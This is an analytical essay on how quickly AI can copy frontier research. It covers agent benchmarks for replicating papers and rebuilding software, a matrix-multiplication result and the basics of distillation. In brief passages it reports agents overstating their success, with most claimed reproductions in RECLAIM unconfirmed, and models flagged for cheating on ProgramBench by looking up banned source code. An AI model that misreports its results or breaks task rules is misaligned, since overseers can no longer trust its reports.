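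Outsiders can't tell how much of this was imitation. Some rivals may already have been working on similar methods when OpenAI announced o1, in which case the announcement mainly gave them a reason to hurry. If so, their quick success is weaker evidence of how easily a lab can copy a method it has never considered.

### A faster way to multiply matrices

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed almost everything about a new method for multiplying matrices, and outside researchers could work from the full argument. Matrices are tables of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply tables divided into four blocks with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this inside each block reduces the total to about n^2.81. Mathematicians write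 ω (omega) for the smallest exponent that any method can approach.

Decades of small improvements had lowered the best upper limit on ω to about 2.371. OpenAI's AI-generated proofs lowered it to 2.258 in late September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in a paper dated 2 October, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The October proof is only 13 pages long and comes with code for the proof checker Lean (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026). It shows that methods approaching 9/4 exist but doesn't give one. OpenAI had not released a record of the model's failed attempts, but readers could follow the proof without it.

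On 22 October, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, gave a version of OpenAI's result that works in every field (any number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). OpenAI's version covered only the complex numbers. Five days later, Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 9 November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) identifies the key new step and relates it to earlier work.

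The computer scientist Rafael Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, found another explicit algorithm, dated 30 October. His starting point is a device from OpenAI's proof that gets three multiplications of polynomials for the price of one longer one. Pass generalised it. Suppose a program has to multiply a polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on, all in the variable z. It can multiply A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on instead. If it then shifts the results by rising powers of z and adds them up, the terms in the middle cancel:

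A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) + … + z^(c−1) A(P_c − zP_(c+1)) = AP₁ − z^c AP_(c+1)

When c is large enough, the two products on the right don't overlap, so the program can read off AP₁ and use it to recover the others one by one. This gives c + 1 products from c multiplications. That alone saves nothing, because the differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials. But Pass, following OpenAI, uses the empty gap between the two remaining products to hold the middle part of one more product. The program then gets c + 2 results from c multiplications.

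Repeating this in many variables, and converting the result back into a method for matrices, gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10, the formula gives about 2.367, slightly below the old record. As c grows, the value approaches 9/4. The algorithm has no practical use because its fixed overhead is enormous.

Pass used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, extensively to study the proof, learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, although he says the main ideas were his. A leading lab's product thus gave an outsider some of the absorptive capacity he needed to master that lab's result. A second AI system, Aristotle, then translated his result into Lean in a single run. Its code is about 3,600 lines long, while OpenAI's is about 20,700 lines but includes a lot of general-purpose material.

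Outsiders needed only weeks to rework a result that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. That shows how much less work copying can take when the inventor reveals everything, but it doesn't show that AI sped up copying more. Experts could probably have worked through a 13-page proof within weeks or a few months without AI, so agents could save little time. AI had much more room to speed up discovery. The last advance before OpenAI's had changed only the fourth decimal place of the limit on ω, and AI then lowered it by 0.12 in just over a week. AI may speed up discovery more than copying in mathematics because a proof checker lets inventors test their work as well as any imitator can.

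Outsiders also learned the limits of the proof they had copied by re-proving its result. Amanov and colleagues showed that the ingredients of the October proof could never give an exponent below 9/4, but left open whether another method could. Maier reports that on 24 November OpenAI released a separate 111-page proof that no method can give an exponent below 9/4, together with a Lean formalisation of the exponent.

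## How AI agents do at replicating research and at new research

A team that copies a training method can't check it with a proof checker, as it could a copied proof. It has to run experiments, and if the results disappoint, it may not know whether the fault lies in its code, its settings or the original paper. Several groups of researchers have given AI agents this job, and others have given agents research problems but hidden the known solutions. Their results are evidence about premise 2, that AI can do the work of imitation, and premise 3, that imitation is at least as easy to automate as discovery.

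### Replicating published papers

The easiest form of replication is rerunning code that already works. In CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, agents install a paper's code, run it and recover known results. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have effectively saturated the benchmark.

PaperBench, from 2025, is much harder. Agents must replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) without the authors' code. Graders use detailed marking schemes that the papers' authors helped to write. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that the best agent initially scored 27% and human experts scored 41%. Those agents are long out of date, but the experts' low score suggests that rebuilding a method from its description is hard.

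Salunkhe and colleagues designed their September 2026 benchmark to measure how much the released materials matter. It consists of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. For each paper, they chose the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim, and specified the result an agent had to obtain. For a paper on tuning a model that handles images and text, for example, the agent had to run the experiment itself and reach an accuracy of 79.42%, within a set tolerance. Each agent had one attempt per paper and enough computing time for the experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 then graded the attempt from its logs and files, accepting the agent's own verdict only if the evidence supported it. Human graders who independently scored the same attempts mostly agreed.

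| What the authors released | Best agent | Papers it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Data only | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

When a leading lab describes a method but doesn't release the code, a follower is in the situation shown in the last row. The follower has even less information if the lab publishes nothing.

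Agents often came close without succeeding. On the 33 papers where they had code but had to train the model themselves, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result for 22 and Muse Spark 1.2 for 23. A follower that recovers most of a method's benefit may not mind that its result falls outside the margin a benchmark allows.

Lack of computing power explains few of the failures. Unsuccessful attempts used on average 29% of their computing allowance, and agents that rebuild software in the MirrorCode benchmark also give up early. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to write out the whole method without checking any of it against the numbers in the paper. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method made this check before using much computing power. Knowing what result to aim for is one of an imitator's main advantages, and these agents often failed to use it.

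A better procedure might fix some of this without a better model. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes instructions under which every claim in a paper becomes a target, and the agent can't finish until its files contain evidence on each one. In 12 runs over four papers, the agent matched all 158 targets. Four papers are too few to show that the method works in general.

### Stronger agents, and people working with agents

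The figures in the table probably understate what the best agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models due to cost. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. However, all four models came out after the papers did, so their training data may have included some of the released code.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a different replication test, built from 100 well-known papers, which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have taken. The agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out, and has an hour and a seventh of a high-end graphics chip to produce the figure by running its own experiment. Many of the original experiments are too big for that, so the agent has to decide how to shrink them while still testing the same idea.

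Falck and colleagues also trained an agent, Faraday, on 242 of these tasks. Faraday is a modified version of Qwen3.6-27B, one of the four models in RECLAIM, and it directs GPT-5.5 to write its code. It outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences that it hadn't trained on. Its average improvement on the other sciences was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

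That result supports premise 1. A company without a leading model started with a small open-weight one, paid to use a leading lab's agent as a tool, and ended up with a system that replicated research better than what the leading lab was selling. Falck and colleagues also think that replication requires some of the same skills as original research, because a paper leaves out much of what its authors did and the replicator has to work out the rest by experiment.

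People working with agents have replicated papers on a much larger scale. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on another 242. Salunkhe and colleagues mention an earlier effort, published in 2019, in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. That rate is far above the 15% in the table, although the papers and the standard of success were different.

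### From success rates to speed

None of these percentages is a speed-up. To see how the two are related, suppose a person needs H days to copy a method. An agent needs a days and succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, a person does the whole job from scratch. The average time is then a + (1 − p)H, and the speed-up is

H / (a + (1 − p)H)

If a person needs 20 days and an agent needs one, the results are:

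| Agent's chance of success | Average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18 days | 1.1 times |
| 41% | 12.8 days | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 3 days | 6.7 times |

Most of the gain comes when agents are already fairly reliable. Raising their success rate from 15% to 41% saves about five days and barely changes the speed-up. The calculation is pessimistic in that it ignores partial results, which a person can often build on. But it also assumes the lab can tell when the agent has succeeded, which is optimistic. In RECLAIM, the grader confirmed only ten of the 43 papers MiniMax-M2.7 claimed to have reproduced.

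The same formula applies to discovery, so Premise 3 depends on how reliable agents are at replication and at discovery, compared with how long each takes people. A replication benchmark provides only the replication half of that comparison.

### Solving problems without the published method

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took 90 problems from papers in Nature's sister journals and removed everything that would reveal how the original researchers solved them. The problems include predicting the products of chemical reactions and finding genes linked to cancer. Each agent had four hours, usually one GPU, and no web search. It could submit answers repeatedly, and each time it saw its score and how far that was from the published result.

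The scores use different scales, so Wang and colleagues converted them into a relative gap:

g = (agent's score − published score) / |published score|

The sign of g is reversed where a lower score is better, so a positive g always means the agent did better than the paper. An agent matched the paper if g was at least zero and surpassed it if g was above 0.1. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, matching 47.8% of the papers and surpassing 17.8%.

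Few of the successes involved new science. Wang and colleagues analysed 900 attempts by ten of the agents. In 45.5% of the successful attempts, the agent turned the problem into a standard prediction task, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Tuning, engineering and larger or pre-trained models accounted for another 37%. Only 8.3% relied on a different approach that drew on knowledge of the field.

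In the cancer problem, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 treated the genes as a network and chose a well-known type of model for networks. Its first submission was 1.7% worse than the published result. After tuning the model and averaging many versions of it, the agent beat the published result by 17.7%. GPT-5.5 did worse on a set of problems about DNA sequences. After 258 submissions it was still 14% behind the published result, because the original researchers had used a model pre-trained on a large amount of DNA and the agent had trained its own from scratch.

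Wang and colleagues present their benchmark as a test of discovery, but reaching a published score by another method is performance matching, because somebody had already achieved that score and the agents could see how close they were to it. Surpassing the score by more than 10% is closer to discovery. The difference between the rates of matching (47.8%) and surpassing (17.8%) doesn't support premise 3, because every agent that surpasses a paper also matches it. People would also match more papers than they surpassed.

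An earlier test gave worse results. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five machine learning papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, but kept the data and the older methods used for comparison. An agent using GPT-5 had up to 24 hours per attempt. It improved on the older methods in one of 15 attempts, and in that attempt it also beat the removed method. It typically stopped making progress after about nine hours, and was often impatient or too confident in a weak idea. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

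A lab can tolerate unreliable agents if it has an automatic test and attempts are cheap. If each attempt has an independent one-in-15 chance of success, a lab that makes 15 attempts and keeps the best has nearly a two-in-three chance of a success. In practice the chance may be lower, since an agent that misunderstands a problem once may do so every time. Both inventors and imitators can use this approach, but only if they can recognise a good result.

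By October 2026, agents were improving on published methods more regularly. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested four agents on 20 scientific benchmarks, and on average each improved on strong published methods. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest mean gain, 10.4%. Gains of 64% and 46% on two benchmarks account for more than half of that, and its mean gain on the other 18 is about 5%.

Wang and colleagues also describe FIRE-Bench, a benchmark that lies between replication and open-ended discovery. Its 30 tasks come from published analyses of language models. The agent gets only the broad question the researchers asked and has to design experiments to rediscover their finding. A follower is in a similar position when it hears which problem a rival has solved but not how.

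### Which target a follower needs

Agents matched nearly half of the papers in NatureBench without knowing the method. In RECLAIM, they reproduced at most 15% of the papers when they had a description of the method but no code. Knowing the method appears to make the job harder.

Part of the explanation is that the benchmarks aren't comparable. Claude Opus 4.7 is a stronger model than the four in RECLAIM, and the two benchmarks cover different fields. NatureBench also accepts any legitimate method that reaches the score, whereas RECLAIM requires the agent to carry out the paper's experiment and obtain the same number.

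Wang and colleagues also made a comparison that removes most of these differences. While checking their tasks, they gave two models the original papers and told them to reproduce the methods faithfully. They counted a reproduction as successful if its score was no more than 5% worse than the published one.

| Model | Without the paper | Told to follow the paper's method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
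| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 of 90 | 21 of 90 |

Both models did worse when they had to follow the paper, mainly because the original methods needed heavier training and more complicated software than a simple substitute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to produce any result on 29 tasks with this requirement, but on only one without it. The difference might shrink or reverse if the models had more than four hours per task.

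So the agents did worse because they had to follow the method, and a follower doesn't have to. It can read the paper, use the helpful parts and replace the rest with something simpler. Neither column covers that situation, but an agent that can ignore the paper should do at least about as well as one that never had it.

For most commercial purposes, a follower needs to match the leader's performance, because customers pay for what a model can do. A government worried about the spread of a dangerous capability should also care more about a rival's performance than about how the rival achieved it. Low replication scores therefore exaggerate how hard it is to catch up.

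Replication matters more when the follower wants to build on the method. A shortcut that reaches the right score on a small problem may stop working in a larger model, while the original method may keep improving. A benchmark score can also fail to measure some of what the method was meant to achieve. Wang and colleagues note that some of the largest gains in NatureBench may have come from the agent pursuing one measure when the original researchers were trying to satisfy several.

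### The same tasks with and without hints

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison so far, varying only the agent's knowledge of the solution. It is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three.

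Each of the 19 tasks starts with the code for one record and leads to the next. In one version, the agent has to find an improvement without help. In the others it gets hints about what the next record-holder did: pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a description in ordinary language, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

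share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record was ten minutes, the new one eight, and the agent managed nine, it recovered half of the improvement. The table gives the averages for the search procedure that did best overall. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% with any procedure.

| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
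|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% or less | 20% or less | 20% or less | 20% or less |
| Pseudocode | 43% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| Description | 17% | 7% | 16% | 14% |
| Short paper | 25% | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| All three | 46% | 41% | 26% | 20% |

OpenAI's o3-mini recovered more than twice as much with pseudocode as without hints, but a description in ordinary language barely helped. For these agents, a leak that revealed the structure of a rival's code would have helped much more than a blog post about the idea.

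DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. Without hints, it often left the code unchanged and so didn't make it worse. Agents also struggled with one record that used a new software module, and they did slightly worse when Zhao and colleagues gave them the module's documentation.

Hints clearly helped the better agents, but that doesn't establish premise 3, because hints help people too. A good programmer with the pseudocode could probably recover nearly all of an improvement in a day or so, while the competitors took much longer to find it. If so, hints help people more than they helped the agents. In 2025, AI may have been closer to replacing people who search for improvements than people who implement known ones, although it was poor at both.

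A follower usually has to copy a series of advances, and the agents were especially bad at that. Zhao and colleagues gave o3-mini all the hints and had it reproduce successive records, each time starting from its own code for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second, and none of the third. When it started the second task from the human record-holder's code instead, it recovered about 60%. Small errors in an early copy can make later copies much harder, which gives followers a reason to want a working version of the original.

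The models in this test are old, and later systems have done much better without hints. In *Progress over Points* (2025), a system using OpenAI's o3 started from the August 2025 record and found a faster program by lowering the numerical precision of some calculations. The gain was about as large as those people had recently been making. A system called Aster then cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight rounds of changes, making it the third AI system to contribute a record, according to *Aster* (2026). Its improvements were engineering refinements, such as better use of the chips' memory. Human competitors had earlier produced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's weights that later proved useful for training much larger models.

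Within about a year, agents went from failing to rediscover old records to setting new ones. The later systems worked without hints, so their results don't show whether hints now help more or less than before. Rerunning the original 19 tasks with current models would show this, provided the models hadn't learned the records in training.

### How far agents stray from what is known

If agents can only rearrange existing ideas, they should be better suited to imitation than to discovery. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested this on 219,655 research ideas from 12 fields. Tang and Yang gave agents five related papers, let them search for more, and told them to propose something new. They measured how far each idea was from the starting papers using a language model that places similar texts close together.

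The average distance was 0.322 for the agents' ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers. The agents' ideas were also more similar to one another than human papers in the same area were, except in mathematics. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was absent from the starting papers, but 90.4% used a method that was absent from them.

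The comparison somewhat favours the human papers. A paper may cite another in passing and be about something different, which would make it look like a bold departure from the paper it cites. The human papers were also finished research, while the agents' ideas were untested proposals. Four of the five language models were small, although the ideas from the fifth, GPT-5.4, were even closer to its starting papers than the other models' ideas were on average.

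A shortage of new questions may not hold AI labs back much. Labs have asked for years how to make a model more capable with a given amount of computing power, and they still need better answers. An agent that proposes new methods for old questions could be very useful to a leading lab, as long as some of the methods work.

Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, studied finished papers rather than ideas. He used an open project in which agents write economics papers that compete against one another and against human papers, with a Gemini model as the judge. For each paper, he measured how crowded the surrounding literature was. Among the AI-written papers, one standard deviation more crowding went with 45 more Elo points, the unit used in chess ratings. That would raise a paper's chance of beating an otherwise equal rival from 50% to about 56%. Zampa found no clear effect for human papers.

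This evidence is suggestive at best. The sample had only 41 human papers, and on the Elo scale the difference between the human and AI results could be due to chance. The judge may also rate papers on familiar subjects higher. The effect is small compared with the average gap of 480 points between human and AI papers.

If Zampa is right, agents would help followers more with some methods than with others. An agent would find it easy to replicate a method that several labs have published. It would have more trouble with a leading lab's newest advance, because almost nobody has written about it and the agent has little more literature to draw on than the inventor had. The lack of literature would therefore hinder agents in early imitation as well as in discovery.

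OpenAI's mathematical results from autumn 2026 show that AI can make at least some important discoveries. The matrix multiplication proof is the clearest example, because the model had no earlier solution to copy. The Navier–Stokes proof is less clear evidence, because of the dispute over how much it drew on other people's unpublished work.

These results conflict less with Tang and Yang's findings than they appear to. People had posed the questions, which were already famous, and the model contributed a new way to answer them. Mathematics was also the field where Tang and Yang's agents were not narrower than people. The proofs came from OpenAI's internal models, which were much stronger than the models in any of the studies above, so those studies may describe limits that the best systems had already passed.

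The mathematical results are less informative about how quickly AI can discover better training methods. A model can try thousands of arguments and discard the ones that fail, because checking a proof takes little time or compute. Testing a new training method requires experiments, and agents did poorly in Owen and Bye's test, which involved a real training technique. Some parts of AI research are much more like mathematics, though. For example, Aster could time each version of its program in a minute or two.

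## Rebuilding software from its behaviour

A follower that wants to copy a rival's program can often use the program itself, which may be better than having a published description. Even if it can't read the code, it can run the program as often as it likes and see exactly what a copy should do. In some tests of this kind of reverse engineering, AI agents have done in hours what would probably take a person weeks.

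### How an agent copies a program it can't read

Suppose an agent gives a sorting program the numbers 10, 9 and 2, and the program returns 10, 2, 9. The agent infers that the program compares numbers as if they were words, one character at a time. The documentation mentions an option called "-n", which makes the program return 2, 9, 10 instead. The agent then tries blank lines, negative numbers and duplicates, because the rules it is considering would give different results for them. Next it writes its own program that follows the rules it has inferred, runs both programs on many new inputs, and investigates every difference.

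OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went through these steps with cmatrix, a small program that fills the screen with falling letters. According to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, the model explored the program for ten rounds and tried more than forty combinations of options. It then wrote a complete version in the programming language C and made five small corrections. Its copy passed every test, and the run cost $3.17. When the model was set to reason less, the run cost $1.04, but the copy mishandled some colour options.

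Rebuilding software from its behaviour suits automation because an agent can run the original on any input to get the correct output. Comparing that output with the copy's usually takes a fraction of a second and no human judgement, and a mismatch shows the agent where to look for the mistake. A rival's benchmark score, however, is a single number that gives the agent little information about how to improve a copy.

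### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR built a benchmark, *MirrorCode*, to find out how large a program an agent can copy in this way. It consists of 25 command-line programs, from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages. The agent can run the original program but can't read its code, and has no internet access. It also gets documentation and, on average, about two thirds of the tests. To solve a task, the agent's program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the ones the agent hasn't seen.

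Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at the launch in June 2026, at 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI regularly updates a leaderboard that uses a harder set of programs, without the small ones, so it warns against comparing the leaderboard's scores directly with those in the original paper.

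Agents reproduced 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one attempt and came within 1% of a perfect score on another four, according to passages from the paper that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in *Import AI 466*. The agents had the most trouble with ruff, a tool that checks and tidies Python code.

The best-known result concerns gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines that biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best copies passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command that edits dates, so strictly speaking no agent solved the task. That may be why The Decoder reports that every model failed on all the largest programs, while gotree counts as a success in the paper.

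Two weeks is 24 times as long as 14 hours, and 17 weeks is about 200 times as long. Part of the agent's advantage comes from working through nights and weekends. If an engineer works 40 hours a week, the agent needed between a sixth and a fiftieth of the engineer's working time. The range is wide because the time a person would take is an estimate.

A lab can't count on such a speed-up for every program, because agents often fail. If a person had to start from scratch after each failure, even an agent that worked instantly and succeeded 56% of the time would make the average job only 2.3 times faster. But the person would usually have a good draft to repair, since The Decoder reports that unsuccessful attempts typically pass at least 90% of the tests.

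MirrorCode supports premise 2, that AI can do the work of imitation. Like the replication benchmarks, it provides less evidence about premise 3, because it doesn't measure how much agents would have sped up the original development of gotree, when people also had to decide what the program should do.

The agents may also have remembered some of the code, because all the original programs are open source. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents succeeded on several programs with no such signs and failed on some that had them, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

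### Why agents failed at ProgramBench

*ProgramBench*, a similar benchmark from May 2026, gave a very different result. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 programs, including the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg, and no model fully rebuilt any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
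|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Limit on each attempt | 1 billion tokens (pieces of text) for most programs | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| What Claude Opus 4.7 spent | $251 on gotree | $3.81 on average |
| Claude Opus 4.7's solve rate | 56% | 0% |

ProgramBench's requirement of a perfect score is severe, because its median program has 770 tests. If a copy had an independent 99% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing them all would be 0.99^770, or about 0.04%. With a 99.9% chance on each test, it would be 46%. One mistake can cause many tests to fail, so real failures tend to occur together and the true chances are higher. But MirrorCode also requires a perfect score, so this requirement can't explain why the two benchmarks' results differ so much.

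The limits on time and steps don't explain it either. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 93 model calls per program, though it was allowed 1,000 steps, and GPT-5.4 made only 16. The agents apparently stopped because they had concluded that their copies were finished. In ProgramBench, an agent can compare its copy with the original but has to devise the comparisons itself, whereas in MirrorCode it can run the visible tests and see that its copy is unfinished.

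Some critics argue that ProgramBench is impossible because its hidden tests cover behaviour that an agent couldn't have found. For example, they say the tests for seqtk, a program for biological sequences, use two commands that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention. Querying the program is little help in finding a command whose name the agent doesn't know, since there are about 209 billion possible names with eight lower-case letters.

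Yang and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They checked all 200 programs and found no test that used an undocumented command or option. If the critics are right about seqtk, that check missed at least one case, and a model could get a perfect score on that program only by luck or from memory. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks 2*, Yang recalled that people had also called an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, impossible when it came out.

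At least one of the tasks was possible. Within a week of the paper, Lieret (2026), one of its co-authors, announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had rebuilt cmatrix, the first task to be solved. At its two highest reasoning settings, the model wrote the program in different languages, C and Python. However, rebuilding cmatrix is little evidence that an agent could rebuild FFmpeg.

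Real copiers can also use methods that the benchmarks forbid. Yang and colleagues prevented agents from reading the program file, but a company with a copy of a rival's program might be able to translate its machine code into more readable code. When they gave four models internet access but still banned cheating, a panel of AI judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly for looking up the source code. A follower copying an open-source product would have no reason to avoid looking it up. But if the rival runs its product on its own servers, the follower usually can't see the source code or the program file.

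### Large programs

Agents can fail to rebuild a program even when they have its source code. In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave agents the complete code of 21 programs and asked them to translate each into another programming language. Hidden tests checked whether the translation behaved like the original. The agents passed an average of 91.3% of the tests on programs with fewer than 10,000 lines, but only 15.3% on programs with more than 50,000 lines.

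The fall is probably less steep than it looks, because the small group has only three programs, one of them 14 lines long. The agents also used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are now old, and spent an average of only 16 to 39 minutes of the four hours they had for each program. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt Apple's configuration language pkl, which has 61,000 lines of code, without seeing any of the code. Opus 4.7 was a newer model, and it also had a larger budget and tests to check its work against.

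Line count is also a poor guide to how hard a program is to copy. One of MirrorCode's programs only selects and reorders the columns of a table, yet Clark lists it at 87,000 lines. A commenter on Epoch AI's announcement objected that most of the programs are collections of standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time. Software of the same length whose parts depend heavily on one another could be much harder to rebuild.

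### Products with a screen

Most commercial products have buttons and menus, so an agent can't test them just by typing commands. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether agents could copy websites and Android apps, such as Trello and Google Calendar, the way a person might. The agent saw only the screen and could only point, click and type. It had to explore the app, decide what mattered and build a working replica. Another AI model then tested the replica against a hidden list of features.

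Xu and colleagues gave a feature one point if it worked fully, half a point if it worked partly, a quarter if it was only a placeholder, and nothing if it was broken. All five agents in the main comparison attempted the same 42 apps. The best average score was 0.530, and no agent fully reproduced more than 22.9% of the features. So more than half of the best agent's score came from features that worked only partly or were placeholders.

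An agent can fail in this test because it never finds a feature, misunderstands what it sees, or can't build what it has understood. On the websites, agents did best at browsing and navigation and worst at features that repeat or run automatically. A monthly reminder, for example, is hard to understand from a few minutes of clicking because most of what it does happens later. The agent also learns much less from each action than it would with a command-line program, whose output it can compare exactly.

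The best agents used Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi. This supports premise 1, that followers can use automated researchers too, at least for this sort of work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra didn't compete, because it was the judge.

Xu and colleagues left out everything that one computer can't reproduce, including payments, live data and features that involve several users. They also supplied fictional content for the replicas. These omissions make the test fairer, but some products get much of their value from what was omitted. For example, an agent that copied the entire Google Maps interface would still lack the map data.

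### Cloudflare's version of Next.js

Outside benchmarks, companies have begun to use AI to copy products. In February 2026 Cloudflare, which runs websites for other companies, released its own version of Next.js, a popular website-building framework developed by its competitor Vercel. Cloudflare said one engineer directing an AI model had built it in about a week, for about $1,100 in model fees. It covered 94% of the Next.js programming interface but couldn't yet prepare static pages in advance. Vercel soon reported serious security flaws in it.

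The conditions were unusually favourable because Next.js is open source, which let Cloudflare use its public code and adapt its tests, and because an existing tool, Vite, already did part of the job. The security flaws also show the danger of relying on tests, since a framework can do everything its ordinary users expect and still be unsafe when an attacker sends it input nobody thought to test.

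Even so, a competitor had a usable partial substitute within a week for an established product that took years to develop. AI labs sell similar software built around their models, including coding assistants, programming interfaces and tools that let an agent control a computer. Rivals with a good model should be able to copy much of this software quickly once it is on sale. But they can't query the tools a lab keeps for its own researchers.

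### Copying a product and copying a model

Clark takes MirrorCode as a sign that very capable agents may be able to reproduce whatever they can interact with, and perhaps even build an industrial civilisation after seeing only the inputs and outputs of ours. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the programs in MirrorCode follow rules that people wrote down, which an agent may be able to infer and write down again.

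A language model also accepts inputs and returns outputs, and anyone with an account can query it. The program that runs it is fairly simple, but the model's abilities lie in its weights, which come from training rather than from programmers. At about 40 characters a line, gotree's code would take up roughly 640 kilobytes. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, about 100,000 times as much. No known set of rules short enough for an agent to write as ordinary code would answer questions as well as the model does.

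The code that trains a model is much shorter than the model, but users can't work out that code from the model's answers, and it would be of little use without the training data and chips. So a follower that has used an agent to rebuild every feature of a rival's coding assistant still needs a model to run it. The follower can rent one, train its own from scratch, or train one on the rival's answers.

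## Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation, or training on a rival's answers, lets a follower build its own model without repeating all of the rival's work. Researchers usually call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

### From answers to training data

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on a small set of answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

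A commercial lab does much the same on a larger scale. It gathers prompts on whatever it wants its model to do better, such as fixing software, and sends them to the teacher. It then throws out the bad answers. A program can check mathematical answers against known results or run tests on code, and a model can judge answers in other subjects. The lab fine-tunes the student (trains it further) on the remaining answers and usually applies reinforcement learning afterwards.

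A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. A lab pays once for the answer to a hard question and can then use it to train every later model.

### What probabilities and text pass on

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Let p(v) be the probability the teacher gives to token v, and q(v) the student's. If the follower can see the teacher's probabilities, it trains the student to reduce

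loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the follower can see only the token y that the teacher produced, it reduces

loss = −log q(y)

In both cases the total loss is the sum over every position in every answer.

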